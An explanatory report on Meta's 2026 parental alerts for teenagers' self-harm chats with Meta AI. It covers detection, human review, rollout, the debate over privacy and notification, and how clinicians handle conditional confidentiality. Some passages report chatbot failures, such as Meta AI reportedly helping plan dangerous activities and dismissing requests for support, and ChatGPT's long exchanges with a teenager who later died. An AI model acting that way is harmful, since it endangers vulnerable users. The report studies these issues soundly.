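# Teen confidentiality and parental notification in Meta AI's self-harm alerts

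## What did Meta change in July 2026, and what do parents learn?

On 16 July 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, began to alert parents when their teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Only parents who have linked their account to the teenager's get these alerts. They learn that Meta sees a possible risk and get advice on how to raise it at home, but they do not see the teenager's words. Supporters think parents need to know about such a risk. Critics worry, among other things, that teenagers who expect an alert will stop confiding. For decades, doctors and therapists have faced much the same choice about whether to tell parents, and much of the useful evidence comes from their work.

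Meta made the change in a year when it lost two trials, over child safety and social media addiction, both of which it is appealing, according to The Next Web's *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with its AI* (2026). A child-safety case in New Mexico ended in a $375 million verdict, according to ABC News's *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). A week before the launch, the European Commission said in preliminary findings that Meta's parental controls were too difficult to use, as Brunskill notes in *Meta rolls out self-harm alerts for teen accounts*.

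### The chatbot, the account and the link to a parent

Meta AI is a general-purpose chatbot with its own app. It is also built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, where people can use it from age 13, according to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families.

Meta automatically gives users under 18 a restricted Teen Account. Parents don't have to turn on the restrictions, as Meta's *Facebook and Messenger Teen Accounts* (2025) explains. The default content setting, which Meta calls 13+ and models loosely on film ratings, applies to posts, videos and conversations with Meta AI. Under this setting, the chatbot should refuse to hold a romantic conversation with a teenager, for example. Parents can choose a stricter setting, Limited Content, which since July has also made Meta AI decline a wider range of requests.

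However alarming a teenager's chat is, Meta alerts a parent only if their accounts are linked through supervision, an optional feature that a Teen Account does not turn on by itself. Both the parent and the teenager have to agree to the link, according to International Business Times Australia's *Instagram Suicide Search Alerts*, which cites the BBC. A supervising parent can also set time limits, schedule breaks and see whom the teenager has messaged in the past seven days.

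The alerts cover self-harm and suicidal ideation, which Meta's announcements nearly always mention together. Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, with or without a wish to die. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passing thought to a worked-out plan. A parent who is told of "suicide or self-harm" could therefore be facing one of several different situations, and only some of these involve imminent risk, meaning signs that a person may try to end their life very soon.

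People on both sides of the argument tend to confuse privacy with confidentiality. Privacy concerns who can see something, while confidentiality is a promise by someone who has seen it not to pass it on. A locked diary is private. What a teenager tells a doctor may well be confidential, even though the doctor knows it. A teenager's chat with Meta AI can be private from a parent on an ordinary day even if no one has promised the teenager that it will stay private.

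### From chat to alert

Before any alert goes out, Meta AI responds to a teenager whose messages suggest thoughts of suicide or self-harm by pointing them to crisis helplines (in the US, 988 by call or text) and encouraging them to talk to a parent or another trusted adult. It did this before July, and it does so whether or not the family uses supervision.

The new alert system runs alongside Meta's existing measures. Meta's 16 July announcement, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, says the company asked parents and experts which conversations warrant an alert, then built a dedicated AI system to find them. Its example is a chat in which a teenager makes a clear reference to hurting themselves, "even if that reference is subtle". "Clear" and "subtle" seem to conflict, but indirect wording probably counts as long as the meaning comes through, which would make the system more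 than a list of forbidden words.

The teenager probably does not need to get far into a conversation either. When Meta first mentioned the plan in February, it referred to teenagers who attempt to engage in certain types of conversation about suicide or self-harm. Including attempts matters because Meta AI cuts many of these conversations short. Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* lists suicide among the topics on which the chatbot will not engage with teenagers. The July announcement instead describes a chatbot that acknowledges the teenager's feelings while directing them to help, and does not end the conversation too abruptly. The two descriptions do not quite match, but under either one, the teenager's own messages could be enough to set off the process.

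Meta says that staff will then manually review every chat the software flags before an alert goes out. This review can catch false alarms about teenagers who are not at risk, but reviewers won't see the chats of at-risk teenagers that the software fails to flag. Meta also ties the review to the period when it is still improving its detection. It has not said that the review is temporary, but its wording would allow it to end the review once the software works better.

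Meta will alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, so the person who checks each alert does not have to be convinced that the teenager is at risk. The reviewer mostly screens out chats that plainly should not have been flagged, such as those about a song lyric or a history essay. Meta accepts that some parents will therefore receive an alert when there is no real cause for concern.

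The alert gives parents little detail. It leaves out the exact message, The Next Web reports, citing CNET. ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026) also says that parents do not get access to the full conversation. ConnectSafely is a nonprofit whose chief executive urged Meta to adopt the alerts, so it is sympathetic to the feature, but it has no obvious reason to misreport this point. The alert comes with expert-written resources on how to approach the subject. *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes sample screens that link to them.

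The parent thus receives Meta's conclusion but not the messages behind it. A mother who gets the notice cannot tell whether her son made a bleak joke, described an old injury or wrote about a plan for that night. She can find out only by asking him, which may be the intention, and his messages stay private. But she has to judge how urgent the matter is with very little information, and she cannot spot a mistake that would be obvious to her if she saw the chat.

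### What Meta has not published

The July announcement contains no figures about the alerts, and Meta has not published the number sent or the share that turned out to be mistaken. Nor has it published the threshold at which its software flags a chat, beyond the example of a clear but possibly subtle reference. There is an argument for keeping some details of the threshold private, since a teenager who knew exactly what triggers an alert could word messages to avoid one. That argument does not apply to the number of alerts or the share that were mistaken.

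Outsiders also don't know who the reviewers are or how much of a chat they read. The reviewers might be clinicians or content moderators with a checklist, and the difference matters most in ambiguous cases. Earlier messages can change how a single message reads. Some cases are hard to judge even from the whole chat. A teenager who asks how to help a friend who self-harms may be worried about the friend, or may be asking indirectly about himself. Meta has not explained how its reviewers treat such a chat.

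Meta has not promised to alert parents within a set time. If a reviewer reads a flagged chat within minutes, the alert could reach a parent while the teenager is still upset, but after a two-day wait for review, the mood may have passed or it may be too late to help.

Meta says in its announcement that it sought feedback from more than 75 clinicians who specialize in teenage mental health. They assessed whether Meta AI's replies to hundreds of prompts suited teenagers and how Meta could improve them. That work is worthwhile, but it did not test whether the alerts identify the right teenagers. On that question, Meta says only that it developed its signals with experts.

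### What parents could already see

The chat alerts were the third addition to supervision in five months. On 26 February Meta announced alerts about searches on Instagram, described in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). Instagram already blocked searches for terms clearly associated with suicide and self-harm and showed helplines instead of results. Under the new rule, Meta would also alert a supervising parent if the teenager kept trying. The terms that can trigger an alert include "suicide" and "self-harm", phrases that promote either, and phrases that suggest the teenager wants to harm themselves. Meta tells the parent that the teenager has repeatedly searched for such terms within a short time. It sends this message in the app and by email, text or WhatsApp, depending on the contact details it has.

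The alert is triggered by "a few searches within a short period of time", a threshold Meta chose after analysing search behaviour on Instagram and consulting its suicide and self-harm advisers. CBS News' *Instagram to alert parents when teens search for info on suicide* notes that Meta gave no exact number. Meta required more than one search because it expected that parents who get too many needless notices would find all of them less useful.

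For chat alerts, Meta has announced no requirement that a teenager raise the subject with Meta AI several times, so one conversation may be enough. Requiring repetition filters out idle or accidental searches, but in chats a reviewer has to screen out such remarks. This makes some sense, because a paragraph about one's own feelings carries more information than a search term. But it also makes the quality of the review much more important than it would be if alerts required repeated mentions, and little about that review is public.

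In April Meta added topic insights, a list of the subjects a teenager has raised with Meta AI over the past seven days. Meta announced the feature in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*. According to the help page, a supervising parent sees at most ten topics at a time, drawn from broad headings such as School, Travel, Relationships, and Health and Well-being, and the teenager can see the same list. A subject appears even if Meta AI declined to answer the question.

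Parents learn less from the list than they might expect. Health and Well-being covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. Meta displays the heading with all of its possible sub-topics, whichever one a teenager asked about, so a question about a sprained ankle would look the same as one about feeling hopeless. In one of Meta's own examples, a teenager's question about how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him appears under Relationships, with nothing to indicate that the trouble is the friend's.

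So before July, a parent supervising a teenager's account could see the outline of the teenager's chats but not what was said. The chat alerts keep that arrangement for nearly everything except self-harm, the most sensitive subject. Parents still can't read the teenager's messages, but the teenager can no longer expect the fact that they discussed self-harm to stay between them and the software. At least one stranger at Meta may now read the messages too, since a person there reviews each flagged chat.

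Meta does not seem to have promised teenagers confidentiality, so it would be wrong to call this a broken promise. Its help page lists what parents cannot see, but only as a description of the product. On the same page, Meta suggests that parents remind their children that whatever they type to an AI "is still data that lives somewhere". Teenagers may still have assumed more confidentiality than that, and an assumption can affect what a person is willing to type as much as a promise can.

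It therefore matters whether teenagers know about the alerts. Before sending the first search alert, Meta notified both parents and teenagers in supervised families. It made no such commitment for chat alerts in the July announcement. A supervised teenager may well have heard about the chat alerts from Meta, a parent or the news, and has at least agreed to supervision in general. But Meta has not said whether it warns teenagers in Meta AI before they start typing, or whether it tells them when it has sent a parent an alert about them.

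### Where the alerts operate

News reports have often confused the search alerts with the chat alerts, which makes the alerts seem to cover more than they do. The dates up to August in the table below come from Meta's posts. The last row is based on two reports from 29 October, Bell's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026) and ABC 10 News' *Meta now alerts parents when teens search for self-harm content* (2026).

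| Date in 2026 | What changed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Meta announces search alerts on Instagram | US, UK, Australia and Canada, within weeks |
| April | Topic insights | US, UK, Australia, Canada and Brazil, with the rest of the world to follow |
| May | Search alerts | EU, Brazil and India |
| 16 July | Chat alerts | US, UK, Australia and Canada |
| 13 August | Search alerts | Worldwide |
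| 29 October | Search alerts extend to Facebook; both reports also mention Meta AI | Facebook as well as Instagram |

In August, Meta released only the search alerts worldwide. It committed to bringing the chat alerts to supervising parents everywhere by the end of 2026, but its announcement confirms them only in the four launch countries.

Coverage was uneven even in those four countries. Brunskill reports that in Australia the alerts went live only for 16- and 17-year-olds with Teen Accounts. Australia bars younger teenagers from holding accounts on the big social networks. An American 14-year-old with a supervised account is covered, but an Australian 14-year-old who talks to Meta AI by some other route is not.

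Sources disagree about which apps the alerts cover. Meta's July post mentions only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. 9to5Mac's *Meta AI can now alert parents when their teens discuss self-harm* lists conversations on Instagram, Facebook or Meta Horizon, the company's virtual-reality service. The longer list may reflect how Meta organises supervision. Meta's *Strengthening Teen Accounts With New Safety Updates on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) describes a single page, the Family Center, where parents have managed Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Horizon since the spring or early summer. The alerts certainly cover Instagram. Facebook has looked very likely since the end of October, when both reports named it together with Meta AI, but only 9to5Mac lists Horizon.

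Meta's announcement does not mention WhatsApp or the separate Meta AI app, where teenagers can reach the same chatbot. If the alerts do not cover those apps, a teenager could have the same conversation on another Meta product without triggering an alert.

### Emergency services

A parent may be asleep, at work, or the person the teenager is afraid of. In July, Meta said it was also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts. In the year before the announcement, Meta made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide from Facebook and Instagram so that first responders could check on the person. That figure covers users of all ages and doesn't show how many referrals concerned teenagers or how often responders found someone in danger.

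Meta's system for alerting emergency services was not yet running for chats when the parent alerts began. Meta set no start date, and ConnectSafely remarked at the time that the company had not explained when or how it would deploy the system. In February, Meta had said that it alerts emergency services whenever it becomes aware of anyone at imminent risk of physical harm. A human reviewer who has just read a teenager's plan to self-harm that evening is surely aware of such a risk, yet the July announcement describes referrals from chats as still to come. Meta has not said what the reviewer should do in that situation beyond alerting the parent. If the teenager has no supervising parent, the announcement provides for no contact with any adult, and the teenager receives only the helpline number in the chat.

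## Who supports the alerts, who objects, and why?

Few of the people who have commented on the alerts think parents shouldn't be told that their child is suicidal. Even Andy Burrows, who runs the British charity Molly Rose Foundation and is among Meta's harshest critics, says every parent would want to know. Commenters disagree about whether a message from Meta is a good way to tell parents, how it affects the teenager, and whether Meta should fix its chatbot first.

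Only some of the commentators were discussing the chat alerts. Larry Magid of ConnectSafely, Brendan Bouffard of the campaign group Fairplay, the clinical expert John Ackerman and the youth researcher Shauna Pomerantz responded to the July announcement. Burrows and other children's campaigners were responding to the search alerts in February, when Meta had said only that chat alerts would follow. Privacy groups have mostly written about bills in Congress. Several suicide-prevention and child-safety specialists were assessing the similar alerts that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025. Some, but not all, of their points apply equally well to Meta AI.

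### The case for telling parents

Magid says that teenagers have a right to privacy, but that parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm. He thinks the alerts satisfy both claims because Meta tells the parent about the risk without sharing the conversation. He also seems to assume that the parent can do something useful with this information, though his organisation, ConnectSafely, says only that such tools may make an important difference in a crisis, and adds that no technology can replace caring adults.

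The strength of this argument depends on how serious a risk must be to trigger an alert. ConnectSafely describes a system that alerts parents only when there are signs of a potentially serious risk that warrants intervention. Meta's rule is looser, because ambiguous chats also trigger alerts. Most people would accept overriding a teenager's privacy when the danger is serious, but it is harder to defend doing so over a remark that a trained reader could not interpret. Magid's statement does not address that case.

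Magid is not neutral about the feature either. He says he advocated for this approach, and Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) includes his endorsement. Neither that announcement nor ConnectSafely's post mentions whether Meta funds the organisation. The announcement also quotes Ji-yeon Lee, a psychologist and professor of counselling psychology, who praises how rigorously clinicians reviewed the chatbot's replies. Lee says nothing about telling parents, so the quote does not show that Lee supports the alerts.

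Meta defends alerts in ambiguous cases on the grounds that it would rather worry some parents needlessly than stay silent about a teenager in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* gives the same reason for ChatGPT's alerts. This is persuasive if a false alarm means one awkward evening for a family and a missed case can end in death. The two errors are harder to compare if a false alarm can also put a teenager off confiding in anyone, or reach a parent who responds with violence.

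More than two dozen suicide-prevention specialists signed an open letter to OpenAI, reported in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* (Belanger, 2025). They wrote that the most acute crises are often temporary and typically resolve within 24 to 48 hours, so contact with other people during that window can prevent deaths. If they are right, a company that waits for a teenager to feel ready to talk may wait too long. Their argument supports involving someone quickly, but that person need not be a parent. The letter asked for chatbots that keep encouraging users to confide in a trusted loved one.

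Christine Yu Moutier, one of the signatories and chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, called ChatGPT's parental controls a promising first step. She urged OpenAI to commit to addressing critical gaps in research on how chatbots affect teenagers' mental health and suicide risk, intentionally or not.

### Parents' authority

Some advocates of notification argue from parental authority rather than risk. They think parents should decide how their children use AI and need information to do so. *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, a paper from the conservative American think tank America First Policy Institute, sets out this view most fully. It criticises Meta's chatbots but does not discuss the company's alerts.

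The paper's most powerful example is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the paper, OpenAI's moderation software flagged more than 300 of his messages as self-harm content, with the rate rising from about two a week in December 2024 to 20 a week by April. His parents later sued OpenAI, and their complaint says that nobody notified them. The software had already detected the danger, so a parent alert would have required only a step that turned the flags into a message to the family.

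The think tank would go much further than Meta. It wants companies to link a minor's account to a parent's by default, and to let parents choose between occasional summaries and real-time warnings. It acknowledges that some parents would want to hear only about self-harm "or something similarly egregious", which is roughly what Meta now offers. But it also wants alerts for certain words, including "suicide", "depression", "anxiety" and "sex". A teenager who mentioned anxiety about an exam would presumably set off an alert. That is less of a problem for someone who believes parents are entitled to this information anyway than for Magid, who accepts a disclosure only when a danger justifies it.

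The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, takes a milder version of this position. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that chatbot safety should start with parents because some families may want tight limits and others almost none. Settings that parents control can accommodate both, unlike a ban. On this view, it is an advantage that Meta's alerts are optional, though most of Meta's critics consider it a flaw.

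### The charge that Meta is leaving the job to parents

Fairplay, an American nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, gave the alerts limited praise on the day of the launch. Its *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026) calls them a step in the right direction. But Bouffard, a Fairplay staff attorney, argues that companion chatbots create a risk of suicide because companies design them to encourage compulsive use and emotional attachment. He says Meta would stop designing Meta AI and its character chatbots that way if it wanted to reduce the risk. He wants legislation that requires safe design and holds Meta accountable for harm.

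His colleague Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director, had made the argument about responsibility more explicitly in February. In *As Meta battles addiction claims in court* (Ortutay, 2026), he criticizes the search alerts, saying Meta is "shifting the burden to parents" and leaving dangerous flaws in its products. He adds that children deserve protection whether or not their parents have signed up for supervision, and that a company should not market teenagers a product that is unsafe without a parent's intervention.

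The objection is roughly that Meta controls how its products work and parents do not. An alert reaches a parent only after the teenager has run into trouble, and only in families that use supervision. On this view, Meta keeps the design that contributes to the harm, while parents must deal with the consequences, often with only a notification and a tip sheet.

Several organisations applied similar reasoning to the search alerts, in statements that DESIblitz collected. Ged Flynn, chief executive of the British youth suicide prevention charity Papyrus, welcomed steps to involve parents but said Meta was neglecting the real issue. He said the parents who contact his charity want algorithms to stop serving harmful content, rather than a warning after their child has searched for it. Leanda Barrington-Leach of the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, told Meta to start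 again and make its systems suitable for children by default. Burrows accused Meta of shifting responsibility to parents, citing his foundation's research on Instagram's recommendations of material about suicide and self-harm. Meta said the research misrepresented its efforts.

OpenAI has faced the same complaint. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents families suing over chatbots, told Belanger that OpenAI's controls make parents responsible, though many do not know that their teenagers use ChatGPT. LAist quotes Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, as saying that parental controls are hard to use and easy for young people to bypass, and that the burden should fall on the companies. His organisation works with OpenAI, so he does not oppose everything the industry does.

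The argument needs to change a little for chat, as opposed to search and recommendations. Flynn and Burrows were mainly worried about harmful material that Instagram shows teenagers. In a chat, a teenager may bring up suicide after a bereavement or a year of bullying that has nothing to do with Meta. A redesign would not remove that distress, and Meta would still have to decide whom to tell. Fairplay's statement does not address what the owner of a well-designed chatbot should do then.

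The chatbot can still make things worse, though. Before the alerts existed, Common Sense Media reported that Meta AI took part in planning dangerous activities and dismissed legitimate requests for support. In September 2025, Burrows also called it "astounding" that Meta had made the chatbots available, according to the BBC's *Meta to stop its AI chatbots from talking to teens about suicide*. If these criticisms are right, they are a good reason to demand better replies from Meta AI, but not to withhold alerts in the meantime. Meta could improve the replies while sending alerts, and says it is doing so.

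The complaint about responsibility becomes an objection to the alerts only if the alerts take the place of something better. That could happen if lawmakers or parents concluded from them that Meta had dealt with the problem and stopped pressing for changes to the product. Bouffard hints at this when he calls the announcement an attempt at good publicity after a scandal. Golin and Burrows both pointed to the timing of the search alerts, which Meta announced while on trial in two states. The chat alerts also came at an awkward time for Meta. ABC News noted that the company had withdrawn an AI image feature the week before, after a backlash from Hollywood, and that 26 employees had just sued it over layoffs.

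Meta's motives are weak evidence of whether an alert helps a family, since companies often make useful changes under pressure. Its record is more relevant. Bouffard doubts that the alerts will work as advertised because Fairplay had previously judged most of the safety tools it examined on Teen Accounts to be ineffective or missing.

### The worry that an alert could do harm

Burrows also objected in February that "forced disclosures could do more harm than good" and that flimsy notifications would leave parents panicked and badly prepared for the conversation that follows. These two concerns conflict. Meta could help a panicked parent by including more of what the teenager wrote, but that would disclose more without the teenager's consent. Disclosing less would leave the parent with even less information.

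Burrows was talking about search alerts, but a parent who opens a chat alert is probably not much better informed, since Meta doesn't show parents what the teenager wrote. Meta includes expert advice with both kinds of alert, but Burrows evidently did not think that was enough.

Ackerman told Mashable that alerts of this kind risk becoming "lip service" unless they are easy to use and lead to real action, The Next Web reported. By that standard, an alert would fail if a parent read it, felt frightened and did nothing, even though Meta would count it as successfully delivered. Meta has not said whether it will find out what parents do after receiving an alert.

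Pomerantz, a professor of child and youth studies at Brock University in Canada, doubts that the system will catch teenagers who want to avoid detection. She said in a Canadian Press report carried by CTV News that young people are good at "figuring out words to use that don't trip the wires". She still called the alerts a step in the right direction, and asked Meta and parents to be honest about how easily teenagers get around surveillance.

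Her objection applies to some teenagers much more than others. Teenagers will disguise what they write only if they know about the alerts and want to avoid them, and someone in crisis may not be thinking about detection at all. Some may even hope that an adult will notice. If so, the alerts would mainly miss the teenagers most determined to keep their parents from finding out, a few of whom will have good reasons.

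### Privacy, and who else reads the chat

The best-known groups that raise the privacy objection have not aimed it at Meta's alerts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, published *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). The article attacks a Senate bill that would make chatbot companies offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations. Mullin objects that the bill treats a high school senior like an elementary school pupil, and that an archive of intimate conversations would attract hackers and litigants or fall into the wrong hands in a family dispute.

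Meta's alerts do not give parents that archive, and no family has to use them. Mullin also accepts that parents should be free to choose services that offer such accounts, so it would be wrong to list the EFF as an opponent of the alerts. But his point about age does apply, because Meta's announcement does not distinguish between 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, who usually have quite different expectations of privacy.

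Well before the alerts existed, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, told a US government agency that teenagers, especially those aged 15 and 16, reasonably need private channels for finding and exchanging information (CDT, 2023). It opposed mandatory parental surveillance tools, arguing that they make it harder for young people to look for information safely. It also cited its surveys on the software schools use to monitor pupils' activity. According to those surveys, the software had led to more encounters with police for young people of colour and had accidentally outed LGBTQ+ teenagers. The surveys dealt with disclosure to schools rather than parents and did not cover chatbots, but they give a concrete example of a safety system that revealed more than anyone intended.

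LGBTQ teenagers were also a main concern in *How should we approach chatbots' mental health and privacy concerns?* (Stewart, Saubestre and Gardner, 2026), an April Brookings podcast where the discussion of young people and AI was about privacy law and bans, not parental alerts. Shae Gardner, policy director of the advocacy group LGBT Tech, recalled searching the web at 15 to ask whether it was okay to be gay, and said a teenager today would probably ask a chatbot. Many young people in that position have no offline support for a chatbot to replace. Gardner warned that cutting them off from chatbots would answer one failure with another.

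This might bear on the alerts, although Gardner did not make the connection. Suppose a girl tells Meta AI that she wants to hurt herself because she is gay and thinks her parents would reject her. Her parents would learn only about the possible self-harm. They would naturally ask why, and she might have to choose between coming out and lying.

Sydney Saubestre of New America, a think tank, objected on the same podcast to treating privacy and safety as opposites, because losing privacy can put someone in danger. Saubestre had worked with young people who had experienced commercial sexual exploitation, many of whom had no adult to turn to, and said that policy debates tend to assume a child has one. The *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* from the Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity, says that AI must never encourage a young person to hide suicidal thoughts from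 parents or other trusted adults. But it also asks for controls built on trust rather than surveillance, and for help in reaching another adult when home is unsafe. The letter doesn't mention Meta's alerts, but a system that followed it would need some way to contact an adult other than the supervising parent.

Some teenagers may mind a Meta reviewer reading their messages more than the alert to a parent, because they never agreed to confide in a stranger at a technology company. Gardner came close to this objection on the podcast, saying that a chatbot may feel like a therapist but is not bound by a therapist's confidentiality rules, and that users often do not understand whether a human will see what they typed. Gardner wants people to have a meaningful choice about what they share, and they cannot have that choice without knowing who might read it.

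Supporters see the same review as a safeguard. Magid endorsed alerts that follow careful review, and Fairplay's statement does not mention the reviewers. Without human review, no stranger would read the chat, but more parents would get false alarms. Meta could at least address Gardner's point about choice by telling teenagers, before they type, that a person may read what the software flags.

Privacy groups also disagree with each other. Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox* reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) supports the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill that would require chatbot companies to alert parents on linked accounts. The EFF objects to the bill because companies might check everyone's age to comply. EPIC (2026) explained its support mainly by the bill's limits on manipulative design, advertising and the use of minors' data, rather than by its alerts.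 EPIC's views on design are close to Fairplay's, and EPIC says the two groups wrote a model chatbot bill with the Consumer Federation of America. A campaigner can therefore care strongly about teenagers' privacy and still accept that parents should sometimes be warned.

Teenagers' own views are almost absent from this debate, though adults on every side have described what teenagers need, fear or will do to avoid detection. Meta says it consults a group of Youth Advisors, but its announcement quotes none of them, and the reports by ABC News, CTV News and The Next Web quote no teenagers.

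### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy a 16-year-old should have, but much of it depends on claims that evidence could support or undermine.

Pomerantz expects teenagers to change their wording to avoid detection, and Burrows fears that forced disclosure will do harm. If many teenagers respond to the alerts by confiding less or having those conversations elsewhere, Meta could know less about those at risk than it did before. Magid's position holds only if this effect is smaller than the benefit of telling parents.

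The two sides also have different parents in mind. Magid imagines a parent who uses the information to support the teenager. Burrows imagines one who panics, and the Jed Foundation accounts for homes where telling a parent is unsafe. All three kinds of parent exist, so the effect of the alerts depends on how common each is and whether the advice that comes with an alert changes how parents respond.

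It is also unclear how many at-risk teenagers the alerts would reach and how many alerts would be false. Bouffard doubts that they will work as advertised. CHILD USA, a child-protection group, similarly criticized ChatGPT's alerts for depending on families to opt in and on imperfect detection. Meta accepts that some of its alerts will be mistaken but believes it has chosen the right starting point.

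Fairplay's case also depends on the claim that the design of companion chatbots is a cause of suicide risk. If most of the risk comes from the product, changing the product could do more to reduce it than any alert. But if most of these teenagers were already in distress when they opened the chat, Meta would still have to decide whom to tell, even with a much better chatbot.

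## When do doctors and therapists tell a parent?

A doctor or therapist who treats a teenager usually promises to keep what the teenager says private, except in certain cases such as serious danger. This is called conditional confidentiality. Clinicians who make this promise have to decide how worrying a remark must be before they tell a parent and how much to tell the parent, as Meta did for its alerts. They also have to decide when to tell the teenager.

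### How the promise works

Under the General Medical Council's guidance *0–18 years* (2007, last updated December 2024), UK doctors owe a child the same duty of confidentiality as they owe an adult. The regulator reasons that without trust, young people might not seek care, or might leave out facts the doctor needs. But it also considers parents usually the best judges of their children's interests, and expects most young people to be happy for a doctor to talk to their parents.

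The American Academy of Pediatrics (2024) gives similar advice. It tells paediatricians to respect a request for confidentiality where the law requires or permits it, but to put the patient's safety first, even if that means breaking confidentiality. It also advises them to see the teenager alone for part of every visit, and to encourage the teenager to share important information with parents as far as he or she finds acceptable. In Canada, *Considerations for privacy and confidentiality in adolescent health care service delivery* (Agostino and Toulany, 2023) also lists time alone with the clinician among the basics of confidential care.

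The Society for Adolescent Health and Medicine joined the American academy in a statement on medical billing. According to Sulaski's summary, teenagers who seek mental-health care should not have to worry about a breach of confidentiality, but their parents still need to be involved, and doctors should help involve them. The statement is about billing rather than suicide risk, so it supports the general principle but doesn't settle when to make an exception.

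Teenagers can rely on a promise of confidentiality only if they know its exceptions before they say something that falls under one. The American Psychological Association's Ethics Code, in the version that took effect in January 2017, requires psychologists to discuss the limits of confidentiality at the outset, unless that is not feasible or would do harm, and again when circumstances change. They must do this, as far as possible, even with clients too young to give legal consent. Psychologists who work online must also explain the risks to privacy. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Ethical Issues in Clinical Practice* is more specific and says patients need to know that psychiatrists will not keep threats of self-harm confidential.

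In a consent form called the *Bakaly client agreement minor addendum*, a family psychologist asks clients over 12 and their parents to agree on what he or she will share. The psychologist promises the young client to "never mention anything to your parents before you and I talk it over together", unless he or she believes someone is in immediate danger.

If a teenager mentions suicide, the clinician's next step is to find out more. *The Impact of COVID on Adolescent Mental Health, Self-Harm and Suicide*, a position paper of the European Academy of Pediatrics, suggests that a primary care doctor learn whether the patient has a plan, what is happening at home, and whether the patient has a trusted adult or friend. The paper associates high risk with patients who have recently attempted suicide and are still considering it, who tend to misuse alcohol or drugs, or who already have the means to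 act. It cautions that its flow chart is not a true risk-assessment tool.

The General Medical Council's *Making decisions* sets out what a doctor should do after deciding that someone else must know. The doctor should tell the young person what they intend to disclose and why, unless doing so would defeat the purpose or add to the danger. They should normally ask for consent and consider any reasons for refusing, but should not ask if they have already decided that the public interest is likely to justify disclosure. The doctor should then promptly inform "an appropriate person or authority" and record the reasons. A doctor who decides not to disclose must also record why.

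The appropriate person to tell is often a parent, but the council allows doctors to tell someone else instead. Its examples of cases that may call for disclosure include abuse. The doctor should disclose only the minimum necessary. The American Psychological Association similarly limits psychologists' reports and consultations to information relevant to their purpose.

Parents do not always accept these terms. In the American Counseling Association's *Confidentiality comes first* (2022), a counsellor named Moore describes negotiating a plan with the parents and the client when parents insist on being involved. Another counsellor, Solmonson, says parents may fear that their child is telling the counsellor everything the parents have done wrong.

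Practice does not always match the guidance. For *A Matter of Trust*, Kafka, Kothgassner and Felnhofer (2024) interviewed 11 patients aged 7 to 15 at a Vienna hospital clinic. One remembered the therapist mentioning confidentiality only very briefly at the start. The researchers concluded that a single explanation is not enough, and they cite an earlier finding that most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental-health provider. In *Seen but not heard*, an interview study of young people referred to British mental-health services because they were suicidal, some said their parents became involved without their choosing it. Eleven patients at one clinic cannot show how common any of this is, but it would be unfair to compare Meta with the guidance as if every therapist followed it.

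### What the law lets parents know

In the United States, who can see a medical record largely depends on who can legally consent to the care. States typically let minors consent to certain kinds of care on their own. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, these often include mental-health care, but the minimum age and other conditions vary by state.

The federal health-privacy rule under HIPAA builds on those state laws. It usually treats a parent as the child's "personal representative", who can see the child's medical records. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children's Medical Records* (2025) lists three exceptions. A parent does not have this status for care that the child can lawfully consent to alone, or for care that a court directs. The third exception applies when, and only to the extent that, a parent has agreed to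 confidentiality between the child and the clinician. A clinician can also refuse to treat a parent as the representative if they reasonably believe that the child has suffered abuse or that doing so could endanger the child. The clinician has to judge this for each patient, so a clinic cannot apply it as a blanket rule.

A mother could therefore have access to her 15-year-old daughter's therapy record in one state but not in another. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Parental access to medical records* adds that state law may separately require or prohibit access in some circumstances.

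In a December 2025 letter, the federal HHS Office for Civil Rights made parents' access to their children's records an enforcement priority and warned clinics that they could be fined for wrongly withholding them. The HIPAA Journal describes a dispute at Fairview Health Services in Minnesota, where parents could not get into the online records portal for children over 12. A law firm complained on the parents' behalf, and the office confirmed that HIPAA permits parents to see their children's records.

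However, a right to see records is different from a right to be warned. The letter deals with parents who ask for access and does not require a therapist to phone a parent after a worrying session. A parent with full access to the portal might not think to check it.

In England, a child under 16 can consent to treatment if they are mature enough to understand what it involves. This is called Gillick competence, after a 1985 House of Lords ruling. The General Medical Council tells doctors to judge it for each decision, because a child who can agree to something simple and low-risk may not be able to agree to something complicated or dangerous. Doctors presume that patients have this capacity from the age of 16. The Medical Protection Society, which advises doctors on legal matters, says that as children become competent to decide about a treatment, they also become entitled to confidentiality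 about it.

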